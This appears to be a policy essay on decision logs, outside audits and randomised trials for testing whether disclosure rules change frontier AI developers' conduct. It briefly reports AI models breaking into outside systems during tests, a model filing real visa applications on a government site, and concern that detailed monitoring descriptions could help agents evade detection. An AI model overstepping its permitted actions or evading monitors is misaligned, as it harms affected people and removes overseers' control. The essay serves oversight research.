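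When disasters are rare, outcomes are also a poor measure of a decision's quality. A reckless approval with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster will almost always turn out fine, and the executive who gave it will seem to have been right. A careful decision can still end badly. A log made at the time lets a reviewer judge the decision by what the executive knew, which is perhaps the best reason to keep one.

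A company's decision may have no clear beginning, unlike a struggle that a police camera can film from start to finish. Staff might spend six weeks discussing a model in meetings and private messages, and give up on longer tests before anybody writes down an objection. An access log would show only the final approval. The company could reveal more by logging its test plan before testing starts, with a date and a standard for passing. If someone later shortened the tests or lowered the standard, the change would appear as a new entry.

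The main reason to restrict police video is the privacy of the people in it. An AI company's decision records may contain information that would help competitors or hackers, such as trade secrets about its training methods or details of weak points in its security. The case for full public access is therefore weaker than for police video, but the case for confidential outside review is about as strong.

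The hardest difference to overcome is that AI development has no settled definition of misconduct. An officer who chokes someone without cause has broken an existing rule, but no comparable rule sets how many planted flaws a company's monitoring may miss before the company must limit access to a model. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a $500 billion disaster. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, because the expected harm is $5 billion, but fails at 3%, when the expected harm is $15 billion. Nobody can currently measure such a risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

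It is easier to judge whether a company followed its own framework, as the bill's yearly audit would, than whether it took too much risk. But the company writes the framework, subject to minimum requirements that the government would set. For now, a log is probably more useful for showing that executives ignored their own procedures or misled a regulator than for showing that they took too much risk.

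### Objections to fuller records

Companies worry that a detailed account of how they monitor their agents could help hackers, or the agents themselves, avoid detection. News that a company had moved much of its computing power into internal research might also push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public needs only a summary, and that regulators and auditors can receive the rest confidentially. Other industries already have ways to share information confidentially. When one company considers buying another, for example, a separate team may study sensitive documents while staying out of business decisions that the information could affect.

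METR, the AI research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has also shown that deep access is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it study their most capable internal models for one report. But voluntary access can be of limited use. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the public version of METR's later assessment of Anthropic left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through the project.

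An outside custodian could hold only the hashes, which would make it less of a target for hackers. It could then prove that the company had altered an entry, but it couldn't show anyone what the entry said, so the company could still refuse or delay access. Holding the full log would solve that problem but require much better security. One compromise is to store the full log, encrypted, outside the company and divide the key between the company and a court. The court could then order the company to hand over its part, though this would be slow in an emergency.

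Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. Critics of an earlier draft of the bill complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But a company just big enough to need a verifier would have about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a $5 million annual audit would take about 0.3% of it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

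Delay could be a bigger burden than auditors' fees. Anthropic says its Claude agents spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for people, so requiring human approval for every step would slow research greatly. This is a good reason to limit mandatory review to a short list of serious decisions and let software log the rest. Reviewers also need spare capacity for emergencies. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and people could handle only 50 a week, they would need almost two years to review them all.

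More detailed records might also discourage frank discussion, as publishing transcripts seems to have done among newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee. A company could limit this effect by logging the decision, the reasons for it and any formal objections, but not the whole debate. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company may avoid looking for problems if it has to disclose what it finds. Confidential reporting reduces the embarrassment, but a regulator could still act on the findings. Making some tests compulsory and having outsiders run them would work better, because the company couldn't choose to stay ignorant.

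Finally, audits can become box-ticking. A company might learn to produce perfect paperwork for decisions it had already made, and Charnock and colleagues concede that developers could treat a list of disclosures as the most they need to do. Brundage and colleagues recommend a separate body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence for approving models that turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one incentive to be thorough.

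An outside auditor could test more directly whether executives are paying attention by slipping a badly flawed proposal into a company's approval process and seeing whether they sign it. American airport security already tests its staff this way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray screens they watch. Pistillo and colleagues note that people are more alert when they suspect a test, so the results would probably look better than everyday practice. It would still be hard to defend an executive who signed the flawed proposal, even if the paperwork were complete.

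## How to test whether a disclosure rule changes what AI developers do

The obvious way to test a disclosure rule is to impose it on randomly chosen organisations and not on the rest. After the Ferguson shooting, the economist Arnold Kling proposed such a test for governments in *Public Officials and Cameras*. He suggested making officials in randomly chosen agencies wear cameras, then comparing those agencies with the rest over about five years, using criteria agreed in advance.

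Instead of running a trial, researchers could simulate a disclosure rule for AI developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) presents a simulation that researchers could extend to transparency mandates and audits, but it doesn't include those cases. A simulation would also have to assume how companies respond to a rule, which is what a trial would measure.

### Why comparing companies is weak

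Suppose a regulator expects *μ* incidents among companies without the rule and 20% fewer, or 0.8*μ*, among companies with it. If incidents happen independently, each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The difference between the two counts then has a variance of *μ* + 0.8*μ* = 1.8*μ* and a standard error of √(1.8*μ*).

To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Researchers usually also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For that, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

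*0.2μ = 2.8 × √(1.8μ)*

*μ = 2.8² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 353*

The trial therefore needs about 353 expected incidents without the rule and 282 with it. Smaller trials would usually miss the effect:

| Expected incidents without the rule | Expected incidents with it | Chance of detecting the 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10% |
| 100 | 80 | 32% |
| 200 | 160 | 56% |
| 353 | 282 | 80% |

Serious incidents are far less common than that, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four cases of models breaking into outside systems. With 20 expected incidents in the comparison group, a trial could reliably detect a fall only if it was about 70% or more.

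Minor incidents are much more common. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, as Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios. Counting them would solve the shortage of incidents but not the shortage of companies. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for trials that randomise whole groups:

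*c = 1 + 2.8² × [(r₁ + r₂) ÷ y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²*

Here *c* is the number of companies needed in each half of the trial, *r₁* and *r₂* are the incident rates without and with the rule, and *y* is how long each company is observed. The variation between companies, *k*, is the standard deviation of their underlying rates divided by the average. If *k* is 0.25, detecting a 20% fall takes about 21 companies in each half, however many incidents each one has. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their *k* is probably higher than 0.25.

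Incidents also aren't independent. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. One of them consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the total could be four or seven, depending on whether those runs are counted separately.

Companies also react to each other, which would contaminate the comparison. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If a rule had forced OpenAI to disclose the attack and Anthropic had been in the comparison group, the rule would have changed what both companies did.

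### A lottery for outside review

Companies make far more risky decisions than they have serious incidents, so it is more practical to randomise which decisions get outside review. Each time someone asked to open an unreleased model to more staff, or to give its agents new permissions, software could randomly decide whether an outsider reviews the request. Researchers could then compare reviewed and unreviewed requests within each company, so differences between companies would matter much less.

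If 20% of these decisions have a serious fault, such as a skipped test, and review halves that rate, a trial needs about 200 decisions in each group to detect the change. Five companies could supply 80 each, split between the two groups. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% would take about 1,440 decisions in each group, which is possible within a year or so if companies log such decisions often enough.

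The lottery tests different things depending on when staff learn the result. If they learn it before they prepare the decision, the trial measures whether the prospect of review makes them more careful. If they learn it afterwards, everybody has prepared under the same chance of review, so the trial shows only whether reviewers correct mistakes. The regulator could still test whether the prospect of review makes staff more careful by telling some teams in advance that they have a 10% chance of review and others that they have a 50% chance.

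For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals waited until judges had drafted their decisions, then randomly sent 5% to 10% of the drafts to staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the board's cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often people appealed or how often the decisions were reversed.

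This is more a warning about how to use reviewers than evidence against reviewing. The programme was also meant to measure the board's accuracy, and the researchers concluded from internal records that meeting the accuracy target interfered with correcting errors. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the study found that the board's advertised 94% accuracy rate was inaccurate. An AI company's reviewers would face the same conflict if the company also used their results as its safety score.

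Teams could undermine a lottery by withdrawing a request selected for review and submitting a slightly different one. The lottery should therefore apply to the whole project. Staff might also learn from reviewed decisions and handle unreviewed ones better, which would help the company but shrink the measured effect.

### Random audit dates

A company that knows when its auditor is coming can prepare. Suppose scheduled audits find that 3% of required tests are missing, while surprise audits find 9%. If the regulator randomly chose which weeks got which kind of audit, the gap would show how much preparation improved the scheduled results. It wouldn't show whether audits improve conduct overall, because the company would expect audits throughout. To test that, the regulator could randomly assign frequent audits to some quarters and few to others, and announce which was which.

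Surprise audits should have the same chance of happening every week, including the week after an audit. Otherwise staff could relax once the auditor had left. A request for building passes or computer accounts could also reveal the date, and managers could then postpone a risky decision by a week. Audits would be harder to evade if auditors examined records from the previous three months instead of looking only at what is happening that day.

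### Staggered start dates

A regulator could introduce the rule in one part of a company at a time, in random order. It might cover coding agents in January, agents that run experiments in April and customer service agents in July. Researchers would compare the parts under the rule with those still waiting for it, so that they would be less likely to mistake a company-wide change, such as a more capable model, for an effect of the rule.

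Medical researchers often use this design when they have few sites. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure* describes a trial in pregnancy care with at least nine clusters of patients. The researchers calculated that they would need 6,300 harmful outcomes for a 99% chance of detecting a 25% fall, so the design can work with few sites but still needs many events. A trial at an AI company would therefore have to count common failings, such as missing log entries.

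The clusters in that trial learned their start date only two months ahead, to leave time for training. Short notice would also help in a test at an AI company, because staff who expect a rule may change their behaviour early, as Phoenix's officers seem to have done.

The more serious problem is that managers could move risky work to units the rule doesn't cover yet. Suppose two units each run 100 risky deployments, and when the rule starts to cover the first, its managers move ten of them to the second. The covered unit now has 90 and the other has 110, so the rule seems to have cut risky deployments by 18%, although the total hasn't changed. Contamination usually made effects look smaller in the camera trials, but here it would make them look bigger, so researchers should also track the company's total number of risky deployments.

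### Checking reports against the facts

Another approach is to test whether a company's reports are accurate, as Olken's engineers did when they dug up roads to check villages' accounts. METR did something similar for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

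A single outside check of a company's report can find an error or a disputed judgement, but it can't show whether the prospect of being checked made the company more honest. To test that, a regulator could randomly divide the report's topics into two halves and tell the company that claims in one half have an 80% chance of being checked by outsiders, and claims in the other a 10% chance. Researchers would then compare the error rates of the checked claims in each half.

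The same employees would probably write about the topics that get more checking and the topics that get less, and might be more careful with their facts in both. They might also move awkward facts into the topics that get less checking, or leave them out. Outsiders would therefore need to look for omissions as well as false statements.

### Outcomes the company doesn't control

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor main outcome, for the same reason that officers' own reports are a poor measure of how often they use force. A rule that works could reduce incidents and still raise the number reported, by leading the company to find and report a larger share of them.

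Better searching and reporting probably raised the count of disclosed incidents in 2026. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth break-in, and staff noticed the gap in August while preparing files for METR. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents while introducing a new process for staff to report them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic also began publishing less serious cases. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

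An outside team could get a more reliable count by searching a random sample of the company's raw records in the same way every quarter. If the team improved its search method, it should also keep running the old one, so that better searching wouldn't look like worse behaviour. Researchers could pair this count with other measures:

| Measure | How outsiders could get it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
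| Missing log entries | Compare the log with server and account records | Staff may use systems that neither record covers |
| Delay before disclosure | Count from the event itself, using raw records | Incidents nobody has disclosed have no delay |
| Decisions reversed after review | Use the reviewer's own files | Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient |
| Unannounced changes to safety promises | Compare versions of public documents | Companies may make vaguer promises |

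A rise in incident reports probably reflects better reporting if missing entries and delays fall at the same time. If those measures stay the same, the company may be having more incidents.

The length of a disclosure delay depends on whether you count from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in in September, about eight months after it happened in January but only about a month after the company found it in August. Average delay can also rise when a company does the right thing and searches its old records. It is safer to measure the share of all incidents found by outsiders that the company had disclosed within, say, 30 days.

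A fall in reversals is also ambiguous, because it could mean better decisions or tired reviewers. Researchers could give reviewers a few old cases again, without telling them, to see whether they still reach the same conclusions. They should also have a separate panel judge decisions from both groups without knowing which were reviewed, since only reviewed decisions can be reversed.

Outsiders can already measure some things without the company's help. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' accounts of what had changed. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, including 70% of those that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. If vague mentions count, the overall figure falls to 30%. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no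 second person coded the changes independently. But Zhu published the data, and researchers could repeat the comparison if a law later required companies to list every change.

It is even easier to check whether a promised document is missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but didn't do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

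### Registration, compliance and access to data

Before the trial starts, researchers should register the main outcome, the length of the trial and the exact analysis. *BMMS* (2026), a paper on measuring language models' compliance with rules, defines a registration as a timestamped record that a third party can verify hasn't changed. Its predictions were in the analysis code before the results came in, but the paper does not call that registration. The same standard would suit a trial at an AI company, where the company and its critics each have reasons to prefer a particular result. The plan should also define compliance, so that nobody has to classify companies as good or bad compliers after seeing the results, as happened with the ten camera sites.

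Researchers should record whether each decision chosen for review was actually reviewed, but analyze every decision in the group the lottery assigned it to. If only 60% of the assigned reviews happen, an effect of 20% shrinks to 12%, and a trial that counts incidents would need about 1,020 in the comparison group, instead of 353, to detect it.

The researchers also need data that the company can't select. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. It also recommends requiring companies to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would give a trial more events to count.

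If a company sets the terms of access, it could bias what the public learns. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but a company with a veto over a trial might allow only favorable results to be published. For METR's later assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to say whether the company had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Researchers running a trial need at least that right and a guarantee that they can publish the main result.

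### Who could require a test, and whether there is time

A company could run a trial voluntarily, but the companies that volunteer are probably the ones most willing to be checked. A government could instead require a trial. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Comparing the states wouldn't work, because the same few companies operate in all of them. The rule would therefore have to include random assignment.

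California has the best opportunity to run such a test. A November 2026 report for the governor recommended mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Two recently signed laws will create a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. There may be too few qualified auditors at first to check everything, so a lottery would be a fair way to decide what they check. The federal government could do the same, since a White House task force has put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

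The strongest objection is that a severe accident could happen while the trial is still running. Singer and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may get stuck with policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. AI also changes so fast that a five-year trial like Kling's would be out of date before it finished.

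But a trial needn't delay protection. Washington assigned its police cameras at random during a rollout the city had already decided on. An AI regulator could likewise send every decision in the most dangerous category to review from the first day and use a lottery only for the rest. It could run each trial for six months and agree in advance to extend review to every decision if an early analysis showed a large benefit. Reviewers who found an urgent danger would have to report it immediately, even if that spoiled the comparison.

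Because of this compromise, the trial would provide less evidence about the gravest decisions than about routine ones. Review might reduce skipped tests in routine deployments but do nothing to stop a chief executive determined to release a dangerous model. No trial of a practical size could measure the effect on catastrophes, so a government that requires review of the gravest decisions will have to do so without experimental proof that it works.
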